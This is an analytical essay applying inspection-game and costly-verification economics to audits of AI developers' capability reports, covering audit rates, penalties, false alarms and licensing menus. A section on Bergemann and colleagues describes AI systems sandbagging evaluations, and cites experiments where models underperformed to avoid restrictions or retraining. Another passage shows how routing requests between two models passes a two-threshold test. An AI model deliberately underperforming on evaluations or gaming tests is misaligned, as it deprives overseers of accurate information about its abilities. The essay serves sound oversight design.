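Suppose the inspector announces an audit rate of 0.55 and the developer believes it. Hiding costs the developer 110 on average and reporting costs 100, so the developer reports. The inspector spends 2.2 on audits for each model, and no capability goes unreported. Without the commitment, the inspector lost 10 on average. The developer loses 100 in both cases, so the inspector's gain comes from preventing harm, not from taking more from the developer.

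In theory a rate of exactly 0.5 is enough. The developer is then indifferent between reporting and not reporting, but von Stengel argues that it must still report, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make reporting the better choice. A real inspector does not know K, q or S that precisely, so it needs a margin above 0.5.

Commitment is not always worthwhile. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) gives the general rule that an inspector that can commit should either monitor just above the level that deters or never monitor, whichever has the lower cost. In the running example, deterrence costs about 2 per model, compared with 50 of harm if the developer always hides. If only one model in ten crosses a threshold, the average harm from hiding falls to 5 per model, so committing to monitor is still worthwhile, although an inspector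 that could not commit would have given up. If only one in fifty does, the average harm falls to 1, and an inspector that weighed only these costs would never monitor.

However, once audits deter developers from hiding capabilities, the inspector finds nothing and loses its reason to keep auditing. An inspector that can skip audits unnoticed will do so, and a developer that expects this will start hiding capabilities even before the inspector skips an audit.

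### What could hold the inspector to its word

An outsider who counts audits will have trouble telling whether an inspector has kept its promise. Suppose an agency has twelve occasions a year to audit and promises to do so with probability 0.5 each time. Even if it kept its word, it would audit four or fewer times in about 19 percent of years. A public draw avoids this problem, since anyone can check the odds in advance and see whether an audit followed each time the draw called for one.

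A statute can also fix how often inspections happen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an Indian data-protection rule that requires certain large data handlers to have an independent audit every year. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. The book concludes that the detection rate within each yearly cycle matters more than the cycle itself.

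The arithmetic is right, but it supports the conclusion only weakly. With a detection rate of 0.4 and twice as many audits, the chance of catching the deficiency is 0.649, which is nearly as good. Cost is a better argument, because automated checks can raise the detection rate cheaply while each extra audit needs people. The calculation also assumes that the deficiency stays unchanged for three years. A frontier model may be out of use within one year, and its developer would know the date of every audit in the meantime. A law on capability reports could set how often audits happen and have their dates chosen at random.

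A legal duty to audit does not ensure that the audits are thorough. Suppose an agency must audit half of all models and meets the quota with cheap audits that find a hidden capability 20 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. Hiding then costs 0.5 × 0.2 × 500 = 50 on average, and the developer hides, although the agency has obeyed the law. Outsiders can check whether the agency met its quota more easily than whether its audits were thorough. The inspector may therefore save money by lowering q, the chance that an audit finds a hidden capability, instead of p, the chance of an audit. Much then depends on who employs the auditors and what they are paid for.

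Earmarking the inspector's budget reduces hiding by reducing what the inspector saves when it skips an audit. That saving is c in its equilibrium condition, h = c/(qH). It excludes money that the inspector cannot spend on anything else and the pay of staff whom it employs whether or not they audit. If 3 of the 4 that an audit costs go on permanent staff and equipment, skipping the audit saves only 1, and hiding falls from 20 percent to 5 percent even without any announcement. If skipping an audit saves nothing, the inspector loses nothing by auditing developers that it expects to be honest, and it can keep up any audit rate that the budget covers.

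Earmarking has its own waste, which Yim (2009) set out to reduce in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*. He looked for the smallest budget that supports a given audit probability when the inspector can choose its sample from cases with "red flags". A simple rule based on random sampling comes close to that minimum when there are many inspectees, partly because the number of flagged cases is then fairly predictable. An agency overseeing five AI developers cannot rely on that predictability. It may need to check no models in one quarter and all five in the next, so its budget has to cover the busy quarter.

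An inspector might also keep looking in order to learn. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in the latest version of the monitoring paper mentioned above, suppose the world switches at random between a high-risk state, in which chances to break the rules arise, and a low-risk state, in which none do. The inspector cannot see the state. If it catches someone, it knows the state is high-risk. If it looks and finds nothing, it grows more confident that the risk is low, but if it stops looking, it learns nothing and may miss the next change. An inspector that considers only today's costs therefore does no better than one that ignores its data. A far-sighted inspector keeps some monitoring going for the information, and offenders who know this break the rules less often, so the wish to learn partly substitutes for a formal commitment to keep monitoring.

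This fits AI in one respect, since each new model changes what may be hidden and an agency that stopped testing would soon lose track. But Che and colleagues find that the benefit disappears if the people under inspection have the same data as the inspector. A developer knows when auditors came and what they found, and it knows its own models far better than they do. The theory also assumes a large population, in which each person rarely gets a chance to offend and ignores how his choice affects later monitoring. A handful of developers, each dealing with the same agency for years, would consider that effect. So curiosity alone is unlikely to keep an AI inspector inspecting.

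Regulators' announcements can also weaken deterrence. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the European Commission has indicated that it will focus on monitoring whether companies that signed its AI code of practice follow it, and that they can expect "increased trust". If trust came to mean fewer or gentler audits, signatories would have less reason to report, unless the regulator strengthened deterrence in another way.

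### One audit and two chances to hide

In the game so far, the developer chooses only once. In practice, a developer typically uses a new model internally before releasing it to the public, and it could hide a capability at either stage. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed this kind of problem at the RAND Corporation. His inspector faced a series of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests, and could examine only a fixed number of them.

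The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. For an AI developer, the periods could be internal use and the run-up to release. The regulator can pay for one audit across the two periods, the developer can see whether that audit has already taken place, and the developer will hide a capability at most once. Hiding saves the developer 100 if there is no audit. If there is an audit, hiding costs it 200 on average, compared with 100 for reporting, so it ends up 100 worse off. Dresher's inspections never miss, but the imperfect audits in the running example give the same balance of gain and loss.

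The game is easiest to solve from the end. If the regulator still has its audit when release approaches, it will use it, and the developer will report. If it has already used the audit, the developer can hide safely and save 100. At the internal stage, the regulator audits with probability x. A developer that hides at once gains 100 if no audit comes and loses 100 if one does, for an average of 100 − 200x. A developer that reports and waits gains 100 if the audit happens early and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100x. These averages are equal when x is one third.

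So the regulator should audit internal use with probability one third and save the audit for release with probability two thirds. By similar reasoning, the developer hides during internal use one third of the time. The regulator should favour the later stage because an audit no longer deters the developer once it has been used.

The developer gains 33 on average, even though one audit over two stages is an average rate of 0.5, which would be just enough to make reporting as good as hiding in the single-stage game. The difference arises because the developer can see when the audit has been used. If the regulator tossed a coin to choose which stage to audit, the developer would gain even more by waiting, 50 on average.

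The regulator could close this gap by drawing independently at each stage, with a 55 percent chance of an audit each time. An audit during internal use would then not make one before release any less likely, and at both stages hiding would be worse for the developer than reporting. But the budget would have to cover two audits, which would happen about 30 percent of the time. Von Stengel similarly suggests that an arms control treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of inspections.

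Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to let the inspectee break the rules several times and gain a different amount each time. His example is the theft of nuclear material, where the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. He proves that if the penalty is proportional to what the violation would have gained, the inspector does not need to know how many thefts have already succeeded. The best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector's best schedule is to inspect in the first, second and third periods with probabilities of a quarter, a quarter and a half.

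That is useful for capability audits, since a regulator cannot know what it missed during internal use. It also gives a reason to scale penalties to the value of the concealment. Von Stengel's proof implies that under a flat fine, the best inspection schedule would depend on the number of violations still to come, which the regulator cannot observe.

Commitment also helps in the sequential game, but less completely. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the inspectee obeys until inspections run out and then violates freely. In the two-stage example, suppose that a violation harms the regulator half as much when caught as when missed. Von Stengel's formulas then give the regulator an average loss of 67 without commitment and 33 with it. All of the remaining loss comes from cases where the regulator audits early and the developer hides before release. A regulator that let developers know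 it had used up its audits for the year would face the same problem.

### When a caught developer hides again

These models either end when the inspector finds a violation or assume that the offender then complies. The running example makes the same assumption by including K in S. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, drop this assumption. In their model, the regulator commits to a detection technology, and a sanctioned firm can pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator must detect it afresh. They built the model for harmful conduct by firms in general, and a companion article applies it to antitrust.

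When sanctions are capped, the game has three equilibria. The firm may comply from the start. It may do harm until the regulator recognises the conduct, then stop. Or it may redesign each time the regulator catches it, so the harm continues. Better monitoring can move firms from endless redesign to stopping once recognised, but only if the regulator invests beyond a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring produces more cases but does not reduce harm. The threshold rises when firms use AI to make redesign cheaper.

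A developer sanctioned for hiding a capability could do something similar by replacing the test that exposed the result, or by splitting the model's functions between two products that each fall below the threshold. Suppose that this redesign costs 30 and cuts the chance of getting caught again from 20 percent to 5 percent. If a second discovery would cost the full 500, with no further chance to redesign, the average cost of redesigning is 30 + 25 = 55, which is less than the 100 for safeguards. The first discovery then costs the developer 400 + 55 = 455 instead of 500. Hiding therefore costs 20 percent of 455, or 91, on average, so a developer that would otherwise have been indifferent between disclosing and hiding now prefers to hide.

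Raising the penalty for concealment by 45 would restore the balance, but the public would still have a dangerous model without safeguards. A more direct remedy would be to require the developer to install the safeguards and prove they work before it resumes sales, and to audit it more often afterwards.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, the companion article, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a known kind of violation, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns. For capability reports, this is a reason to prefer auditors who follow one developer's models over time, though those auditors may also grow close to the company.

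Jin and colleagues also consider what happens when AI tools flag suspected violations and people must review them. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 test records, of which 10 conceal something. It correctly flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, for a total of about 58 flags. Reviewers who can check only 20 flags will find fewer than 3 hidden results on average. Scanning 2,000 such records would double the number of flags, but the reviewers would find no more hidden results. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1 percent, there would be about 18 flags, and the reviewers would find all 8 hidden results. Jin and colleagues conclude that when human review is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of monitoring.

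### False alarms and the range of workable penalties

False alarms hurt honest developers as well as inspectors. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter from a book on verifying data, observes that both players want to avoid them, which is one reason a model of pure conflict fits inspection badly. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspections over time in which false alarms can occur. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee will behave legally if the inspector announces procedures that look plausible.

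A false alarm matters for capability reports because a developer below the threshold has a way to protect itself. It can report a crossing that has not happened, accept the safeguards and the delay, and avoid the risk of a wrongful penalty. Let α be the chance that an audit raises a false alarm, so that a truthful report of no crossing costs the developer p × α × S on average. It will report a false crossing if that exceeds K. Honest reports from both kinds of developer therefore require

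K / (pq) ≤ S ≤ K / (pα).

With α at 0.05, S must lie between 500 and 4,000. The upper limit is always q/α times the lower one, whatever the audit rate or reporting burden. At an α of 0.2 the range shrinks to between 500 and 1,000, and it disappears if audits flag innocent developers as often as guilty ones. More audits would lower both limits by the same proportion, so only a more accurate test can increase the ratio between them.

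In a voluntary scheme the upper limit may be much lower, because an honest developer can leave. Suppose membership is worth 20 to such a developer after its ordinary costs. Doubling S from 500 to 1,000 would raise its average loss from false alarms from 12.5 to 25, so it would leave.

A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 applies this trade-off to an international agreement among AI developers. Its author reports having no formal training in game theory or computer science and using AI to check the calculations. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat, or stay outside. The values are all illustrative, though the units could be billions of euros. Membership is worth 0.48, and following the rules costs 0.20. Cheating avoids that cost and brings an additional gain of 0.35, less 0.10 spent on hiding. A cheater faces a sanction with probability 0.5, and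 an honest member with probability 0.06.

Cheating is worth 0.45 more than following the rules before any sanction, and it raises the chance of a sanction by 0.44. The fine must therefore exceed 0.45/0.44, or about 1.023. Honest membership is worth 0.28 before any wrongful sanction, so the fine must stay below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.667. The arithmetic is correct, as are the author's other results, including the fine of 1.46 that leaves the same margin on both sides. The range is sensitive to the chance of wrongly punishing honest members:

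| Chance of sanctioning an honest member | Smallest fine that stops cheating | Largest fine that keeps honest members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.957 | 9.333 |
| 0.06 | 1.023 | 4.667 |
| 0.12 | 1.184 | 2.333 |
| 0.18 | 1.406 | 1.556 |
| 0.20 | 1.500 | 1.400 |

No fine works once that chance passes about 0.19. The author raises and lowers each input by half and finds that participation fails if too few developers join, while honesty fails if the fine or the chance of catching cheaters drops by half.

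The model assumes a 50 percent chance of sanctioning a cheater, which is optimistic compared with the 20 percent in the running example. At 20 percent, the smallest workable fine rises to about 3.21, which leaves a narrow range of workable fines below 4.667. The model also treats that chance as fixed, as Becker did, so it leaves out the inspector's temptation to stop looking once members behave. If inspectors acted in their own interest, a larger fine might only make them look less often.

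The author also sets the value of staying outside the agreement at zero, which may be too low. The gain of 0.35 comes from doing what the rules forbid, and a developer outside the agreement could do the same thing openly, without a fine. The figure of 0.48 for membership may already account for this, but the author does not say so. If that figure does not account for it, honest membership is worth at most 0.28 and staying outside is worth 0.35, so no fine would persuade the developer to join.

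## Which reports should be checked most?

The inspector in the inspection game chose its audit rate before learning anything about the developer. A regulator can do better, because it reads each report before deciding whether to audit. It could audit developers that admit to crossing a threshold at a different rate from those that claim to have found nothing. Models of costly verification address this choice. In them, one side has private information, the other can check a claim only at a cost, and the aim is to keep claims honest with as few checks as possible.

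### Townsend's borrower

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why most loans have a fixed repayment. A borrower and a lender would often share risk better if the repayment depended on how well the borrower's project did. But only the borrower sees how the project turned out, and proving it to the lender costs money, such as auditors' fees. A contract in the model therefore states the repayment for each possible result and which results the borrower must prove.

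The borrower must owe the same repayment for every result he can report without proof, or he would always report the one with the smallest repayment. For a result he must prove, the repayment plus the cost of proof must be lower than this fixed repayment, or he would never ask for verification. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract verifies only results below a certain level, because a borrower who did well would otherwise claim a bad result. Ordinary debt works this way: the borrower pays a fixed sum when things go well and goes through a costly bankruptcy when they go badly.

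A lender need not check every claim of a bad result. Suppose a project returns either 50 or 200. The borrower owes 80 after a good result and 40 after a bad one, and the lender takes everything from a borrower it catches lying. If the lender verifies every such claim, a borrower with 200 keeps 120 by telling the truth and nothing by lying, so the threat is much stronger than necessary. If the lender verifies only a share π of those claims, lying leaves the borrower with 160 × (1 − π) on average. When π is 0.25, that average is 120, the same as for telling the truth, so the lender can skip three of every four checks. Townsend uses a similar case with two possible results to show that random verification can beat the best non-random scheme, and he calls this a major criticism of his own main model.

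### The reports a liar would make

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) allows random audits from the start. In its model, a collector, such as a tax office or a band of brigands extorting a village, wants money from people whose wealth it does not know. For each level of wealth a person might report, the collector commits in advance to a payment, a chance of an audit, and a revised payment if the audit confirms the report. It can take no more than a person owns, and it never pays anyone more than it collects from them.

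In the worked example, half the people have wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. The following scheme raises the most money after audit costs.

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | – |

Someone with 3 who tells the truth keeps 0.8. If he claims to have 2, he keeps 1 with probability 0.8 and loses everything if audited. If he claims to have 1, he keeps 2 with probability 0.4 and again loses everything if audited. Both lies are worth 0.8 on average, so he gains nothing by lying.

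Border and Sobel prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report, because nobody gains by making it falsely. They admit that auditing the poor most often may seem paradoxical, but point out that low reports trigger the audits, not low wealth. A collector that has committed itself audits low reports most often however many people are rich, whereas an inspector without commitment gives up when violations are rare.

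The rebate in the second row is less intuitive. Someone who has 2 and reports it truthfully pays all of it up front, then gets it back if an audit confirms the report. The high initial payment discourages someone with 3 from reporting 2, since they could never get the refund, while the refund compensates those who report honestly. In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) refine this result by describing a narrower class of schemes, which they call tight, and argue that a collector loses nothing by choosing only among those.

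Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, assumed that the people being audited are risk-averse. They showed that random verification can still be best, according to Ahmadzadeh (2026) in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*. Large rebates paid at random become less useful, because risk-averse people value a gamble at less than its average payoff. Border and Sobel note that with risk aversion, pushing payments to their extremes is generally no longer efficient, but reports with lower payments still get more audits.

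For capability reports, the reporting burden corresponds to the payment. A developer bears this burden only if it reports crossing a threshold, so reports of low capability are the suspect ones. A model that its developer calls dangerous still needs checks that its safeguards work, but the developer has already disclosed what an audit for hidden capabilities would look for.

### Audit rates for three capability levels

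Some developers neither admit nor deny a crossing but report that they cannot rule one out, and add safeguards as a precaution. Kaplow and Shavell extend their theory to several acts of different severity, and the extension gives an audit rate for each kind of report.

Let r_i be the burden that follows report i, r_max the burden at the highest level, and s the total loss of a developer caught lying. A developer at the highest level that makes report i instead bears r_i for certain. With probability p_i an audit exposes it, and it then loses a further s − r_i. An honest report would cost it r_max. The lie gains it nothing if r_i + p_i × (s − r_i) is at least r_max, and the lowest audit rate that achieves this is

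p_i = (r_max − r_i) / (s − r_i).

The regulator only has to deter developers at the highest level. Developers at other levels who make the same false report risk the same loss but save less, so an inspection rate that deters the highest-level developers also deters the others.

Suppose there are three levels. A developer that finds nothing has no burden, one that cannot rule out a crossing has a burden of 40, and one that reports a crossing has a burden of 100. A developer that is caught loses a total of s = 500 at every level.

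| Report | Burden | Audit rate if audits never miss | Audit rate if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous found | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Crossing not ruled out | 40 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Threshold crossed | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Kaplow and Shavell account for missed violations only in their single-act model. The last column adapts their formula by dividing each rate by q, which assumes that an audit is equally likely to expose either lie.

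As in the running example, a developer whose model has crossed the threshold loses 100 if it says so, and 100 on average if it claims to have found nothing. If it claims only that it cannot rule out a crossing, it loses 40 for certain and has a 13 percent chance of losing another 460, for an average loss of about 100. It therefore gains nothing from either lie. A developer at the middle level does better by telling the truth, because it loses 40 by doing so and would lose 100 on average by claiming to have found nothing.

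Setting a separate audit rate for each reported level saves audits. Suppose that, of ten models in a year, five belong at the lowest level, three in the middle and two at the top. A regulator that audited every report at the rate needed for the lowest level would carry out five audits on average. With separate rates, it would carry out about three and a half, and developers would be just as honest.

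The burden at the highest level affects the audit rate for every report below it. If the burden of a crossing rises from 100 to 150, the audit rates for the two lower reports rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.33 to 0.60. If the burden exceeds 200, no audit rate can keep the lowest reports honest unless audits improve or the total loss rises. A regulator that adds demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models therefore has to spend more on auditing models that developers report as harmless.

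Raising the middle burden has the opposite effect. If a developer that cannot rule out a crossing must bear a burden of 60 instead of 40, the audit rate for its report falls from 0.33 to 0.23, because the false report now saves the developer less. But some of the models at that level would then carry safeguards they do not need.

The regulator can also use information it has before any report arrives. Border and Sobel suggest that a tax office could group people by occupation or address and audit the low reports within each group. Similarly, a regulator could group models by the computing power used to train them. If no model in the lower-compute group could plausibly reach the highest capability level, the largest hidden burden in that group is 40 instead of 100, and the audit rate for reports that nothing was found falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

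The ranking of the two lower reports is less certain than the table implies. To expose a false claim that a model is harmless, an auditor has to find substantial dangerous ability where the developer reported none. To expose a false claim of uncertainty, the auditor has to show that the model is clearly over a threshold that everyone agrees it is near. That is harder, so q may be lower. If q is only 0.2 for the middle report, the required audit rate is 0.65, higher than the 0.50 for the lowest. Developers have been willing to announce that they cannot rule out a crossing, and if an audit can seldom prove that they knew more, the middle report may be the safer way to conceal one.

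In theory, rebates could reduce the number of audits further. Suppose audits never miss, and a developer that cannot rule out a crossing has to pay a deposit of 30 on top of its burden of 40. A developer that made this report to hide a crossing would then bear 70 for certain, so the audit rate could fall from 13 to 7 percent. To leave honest developers no worse off, the refund would have to average 30, which means paying 430 to each developer whose report an audit confirms. In an early version of Border and Sobel's example, the collector likewise did best by offering ever larger rewards with ever smaller probability. They ruled out such schemes partly because nobody would believe the promise. Developers would have similar reason to doubt a government that promised a technology company 430 million dollars for an honest report.

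Modest refunds are also hard to promise credibly. Border and Sobel observe that having to pay a refund after an audit gives the collector another reason not to audit.

### Hiding a capability and faking one

The formula leaves the highest report unaudited because a false one would only cost the developer money. There may also be a physical reason not to worry about exaggeration. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who does not know an AI system's abilities or goals and uses evaluations to decide how much freedom to allow it. The system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one by passing a test that is beyond it.

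Bergemann and colleagues' first application is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The designer uses a system's score to set a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit. They prove that systems will perform at their true ability only if the cap never falls as the score rises. Otherwise a strong system can score low to get a higher cap.

Suppose two AI systems choose actions on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The weaker can reach 0.6, and its aims are close to the designer's. The stronger can reach 0.9, but it wants to go much further than the designer would like. With full knowledge, the designer would cap the weaker at 0.6 and the stronger at 0.5. But the stronger system would then pretend to be the weaker one, so the designer has to give it a cap at least as high as the weaker one's. If the two systems are equally likely, the best choice under the model's assumptions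 is to cap both at 0.6, so the evaluation makes no difference.

The result reverses if stronger systems have better aims. The designer then wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to score low, and evaluations work as well as if the designer knew everything. Frontier safety policies usually set stricter conditions for more capable models, which rewards low scores. Bergemann and colleagues' example has no audits or penalties to offset that reward.

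The agents in their model are AI systems, so applying it to the companies that build them is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for demonstrated results, because a developer can leave out a test or run it badly, but it cannot hand over a working exploit that its AI system is unable to produce. The inference is weaker for written statements, since any developer can write that it cannot rule out a crossing. It might do so to avoid a wrongful penalty, or to impress investors if the safeguards are cheap.

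A regulator can deal with false high reports without an audit by asking for the results behind them, since a developer that wants to be believed has every reason to supply them. But no single result proves that an ability is missing, and a developer that submits a low report may have run a hundred tests and submitted only the ninety that its model failed. The regulator therefore has to audit low reports, so the cost of checking falls on them.

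The model itself may also hide a capability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or further training to remove the ability. A developer that accurately reports such a score has not lied, but an audit could still find an unreported capability.

### When the regulator can only grant or refuse

Some regulators cannot impose large fines and can only allow or block a release. Blocking still deters lies, because the developer loses the launch. Suppose a launch is worth 250 to the developer without safeguards and 150 with them, and the regulator blocks any model whose report turns out to be false. If p is the chance of an audit and q is the chance that an audit finds a hidden capability, hiding it is worth 250 × (1 − pq) on average, so honesty is at least as good when pq is 0.4 or more. With q at 0.4,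 the regulator has to audit every report that claims nothing dangerous. If the launch is worth 500 without safeguards and 400 with them, auditing half of those reports is enough at the same q.

The value of the launch thus takes the place of S, the total loss if caught. Refusal is a severe punishment only when the launch is valuable, so it is mild for a company whose launch would barely pay for its safeguards. If the launch is worth 120 without safeguards and 20 with them, pq must be at least 0.83 to deter a false report, which a regulator with q at 0.4 cannot reach.

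Economists have studied verification without payments mostly as a problem of allocation. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), as Ahmadzadeh describes their work, consider someone who is deciding which of several people to give an object to and can check their private information at a cost. A government choosing a developer for a defence contract would be in a similar position. If it wanted the most capable model, developers would have reason to exaggerate, so high reports would be the suspect ones. The same company might understate a capability to a safety regulator and overstate it to a procurement office. A regulator that could see both reports could check them against each other without an inspection.

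Ahmadzadeh's own model concerns a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm but can neither fine nor pay it. Only the firm knows how strict a limit it could tolerate, but the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals this. If the limit is too strict, the firm can shut down or move abroad, and both sides get nothing. A clean firm is tempted to pose as a dirty one to get a looser limit, much as the developer of a dangerous AI model is tempted to present it as harmless to get looser conditions.

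If the regulator can commit to everything in advance, its best policy divides firms into up to three groups. The cleanest firms all get the same limit without inspection. The regulator inspects firms in the middle group with some probability, always less than one. It turns away the dirtiest firms because their output is not worth the cost of dealing with them. An honest firm in the middle group gets a looser limit if it is inspected than if it is not. Liars gain only when they are not inspected, so the looser limit rewards honest firms without rewarding liars. An AI regulator could copy this by giving faster approval or lighter paperwork to developers whose reports had survived an audit.

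Ahmadzadeh then considers a regulator that can commit to the limits but not to the inspections. It can announce that any firm asking for leniency will get an impossibly strict limit unless an inspection takes place. The firm would reject that limit, leaving the regulator with nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. This regulator does as well as it would under the best policy without random inspections, though not as well as with full commitment. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does no better and may do worse, because it ends up inspecting some firms that it would prefer to reject without inspecting.

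This suggests another way to keep an AI regulator auditing. A law could bar the release of any model with a low report until the regulator has audited that report. Skipping the audit would then block the launch, and the developer would complain. However, the regulator would have to audit every low report. In the earlier example of ten models, that means five audits of reports of nothing found instead of two and a half, which is manageable when there are only a few developers.

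The argument depends on the regulator wanting the model released. An agency that expected more blame for an accident than for a delay could leave the report unread and the model unreleased. Ahmadzadeh also considers a regulator that promises only to inspect whenever the firm asks. If the best policy without random inspections turns no firm away, the regulator can achieve it with this promise alone. A developer with a right to a prompt audit would not have to depend on the agency wanting the release.

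Random checks lose much of their value when commitment is weak. Border and Sobel also find this when the collector cannot credibly promise a rebate and everybody expects it to take everything after an audit. The collector can then do as well by auditing each report either always or never as it can with random audits. The savings from random audits in the three-level table therefore depend on developers believing the regulator's promises.

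Ahmadzadeh assumes that inspections never miss, which is far from a q of 0.4. He contrasts his results with a model by Banks (1989) in which an agency requests a budget, inspections are imperfect and the other side cannot commit to anything. In that model's only equilibrium, everyone makes the same request, so the requests contain no information. Capability audits are imperfect too, so if the regulator could not commit either, developers' reports might become equally uninformative, with every model described as just below the threshold.

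### Rules with several thresholds

A regulator may be unable to look inside a company and may have to rely on tests of the finished service. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when such a regulator can keep out every provider that breaks a rule without losing any that obey it. In their scheme, each provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks from a menu of licences, each of which ties the provider's earnings to test results. The aim is for providers that break the rule to expect a loss under every licence and stay out, while those that obey it find at least one licence profitable.

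This is easy to arrange for a single limit. Suppose a service must keep harmful help below 20 percent of test requests. The fee is 8, and the licence lets the provider earn 10 if the service refuses one randomly chosen harmful request and nothing if it helps. If the service helps with 15 percent of requests, the provider earns 8.5 on average, which is more than the fee, so it enters. If the service helps with 30 percent, the provider earns 7 on average and does not enter.

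Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists if and only if the set of failing test results is closed and convex. Convex means any mixture of two failing results also fails. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a service at exactly 20 percent fails.

Part of the proof uses the fact that, under any licence, a provider that switches at random between two services earns the average of what each would earn alone. A licence that lets the mixture cover the fee therefore lets at least one of the two services cover it. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant but both services as failing, the regulator cannot admit the mixture without also admitting a failing service. The boundary matters because average earnings change gradually with the results. If every service just above 20 percent loses money or breaks even, a service at exactly 20 percent cannot make a profit.

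Rules with two limits usually fail the condition. Suppose a service must help with fewer than 20 percent of harmful requests about hacking and fewer than 20 percent about biological weapons. One model helps with 30 percent of the hacking requests and none of the others, and a second model does the reverse, so each model breaks the rule on its own. A provider that sends each request to one of the two models at random will help with 15 percent of each kind and pass. Neither model is any safer, and someone who keeps repeating a hacking request will soon reach the model that helps with hacking.

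Safety policies for frontier models typically have several thresholds, and crossing any one of them triggers new duties. The failing set is therefore a union of several sets. Singh and colleagues point out that such a union is typically not convex, even when each set is. Rules about a model's accuracy for its worst-served group of users have the same problem.

One remedy they discuss is to count every mixture of failing results as failing. This keeps out all the offenders, but it also turns away some providers that obey the rule. In the example, a service would pass only if its two percentages added up to less than 20. A model that helps with 12 percent of hacking requests and 10 percent of biological ones would fail, although it is well below both limits.

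Singh and colleagues developed the theorem for predictive models and tested it on rules about fairness and misleading features in data, so extending it to dangerous capabilities takes some care. Their basic model assumes that providers know in advance how their service will perform, but developers of frontier models often don't. The loophole does not depend on that assumption, however. Many AI services already send different requests to different models, so a developer could end up with a mixture that passes without intending to deceive anyone.

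Changing the test would close the loophole in some cases. If each model always answers the same requests, a tester who sends every request five times will reach the model that helps with hacking at least once in 97 percent of cases, and will measure a rate of about 29 percent instead of 15. An auditor with access to the company could test the two models separately. The rule would then apply to each model instead of the service as a whole, so this particular mixture would no longer be a problem.

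## What if a developer can choose not to find out?

Every developer considered so far knows what its model can do and decides what to say about it. But a developer also decides what to test, so it may choose to stay ignorant even if the law requires it to report everything it knows.

### Why silence should give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) suggests that a seller should not profit from staying silent about quality. It considers a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing,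 they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even though no law requires it and he will never see these buyers again.

Economists call this unravelling. A seller with a full box says so because buyers would otherwise lump him in with everyone else. Buyers then think worse of the sellers who stay silent, so the best of those has a reason to speak too, and so on down to the seller with an empty box. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

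If this worked for AI, developers of harmless models would prove their models were harmless, and customers and regulators would treat every other model as dangerous. But Grossman assumes that buyers can check the seller's statement for free, by counting the apples, and nobody can check so easily that a model is harmless.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can publicise favourable benchmarks while saying little about limitations. In its experiment, participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants with no information about quality used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when poor ones were common, whereas Grossman's buyers would have assumed the worst.

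In the standard theory, a disclosure cost keeps some firms silent because disclosing is no longer worth it to them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, find that when investors interpret disclosures with some error and the cost is small, every firm discloses, because investors may mistake a weak firm for a better one. This result does not carry over directly to AI developers. In the model, every firm that discloses bears the cost, but the reporting burden, K, falls mainly on developers with a crossing to report.

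The most serious problem for capability reports is that outsiders may not know whether the developer has any information. Ronald Dye raised this objection to unravelling in 1985. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes it in a model where each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. Buyers cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never looked, so they assume that a silent firm's product has the average harm of all silent firms' products. A firm that learns its product is more harmful than that average therefore stays silent.

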